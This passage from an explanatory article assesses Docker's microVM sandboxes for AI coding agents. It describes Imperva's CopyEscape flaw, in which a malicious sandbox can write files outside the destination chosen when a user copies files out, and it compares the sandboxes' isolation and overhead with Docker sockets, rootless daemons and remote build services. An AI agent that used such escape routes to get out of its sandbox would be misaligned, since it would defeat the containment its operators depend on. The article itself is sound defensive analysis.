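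Sandboxes that didn't share a host directory were also at risk. Docker tells people who use them to transfer files with its file-copying command, and Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports a flaw in that command, which Docker later confirmed in sbx as well. When a user copied files out of a malicious sandbox, the sandbox could create or overwrite files outside the chosen destination.

Even with these flaws, a microVM is no worse than a mounted Docker socket, which gives control of the host's daemon without the need to exploit a flaw. But the flaws are hard to reconcile with Docker's description of the isolation as "complete". Users who rely on the boundary need to install updates promptly.

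### Overhead and alternatives

Docker acknowledges that a virtual machine and a second daemon use more resources than a container, but there seem to be no published measurements of the start-up time or memory use of its sandboxes. An article on Docker's website warns readers not to borrow the figures for Firecracker, another microVM system, which starts in 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. Docker wrote its own virtual machine software, so the figures for its sandboxes may be quite different.

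Sandboxes use more disk space because they don't share images. Five AI agents that each need the same 2 GB image would use about 10 GB, while with the host's daemon they could share one copy.

A rootless Docker daemon inside a container would probably use less memory and would also keep the AI agent away from the host's daemon. But its containers share the host's kernel, and the outer container usually needs exceptions to Docker's normal isolation.

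With a remote build service, the AI agent sends the source code to another machine and gets back an image, so a malicious build step doesn't run on the machine that holds the user's files. The user has to trust the service with the code and let the AI agent use an account there. A service that only builds images also can't run the online shop's test database, so the AI agent would still need a daemon for its tests.
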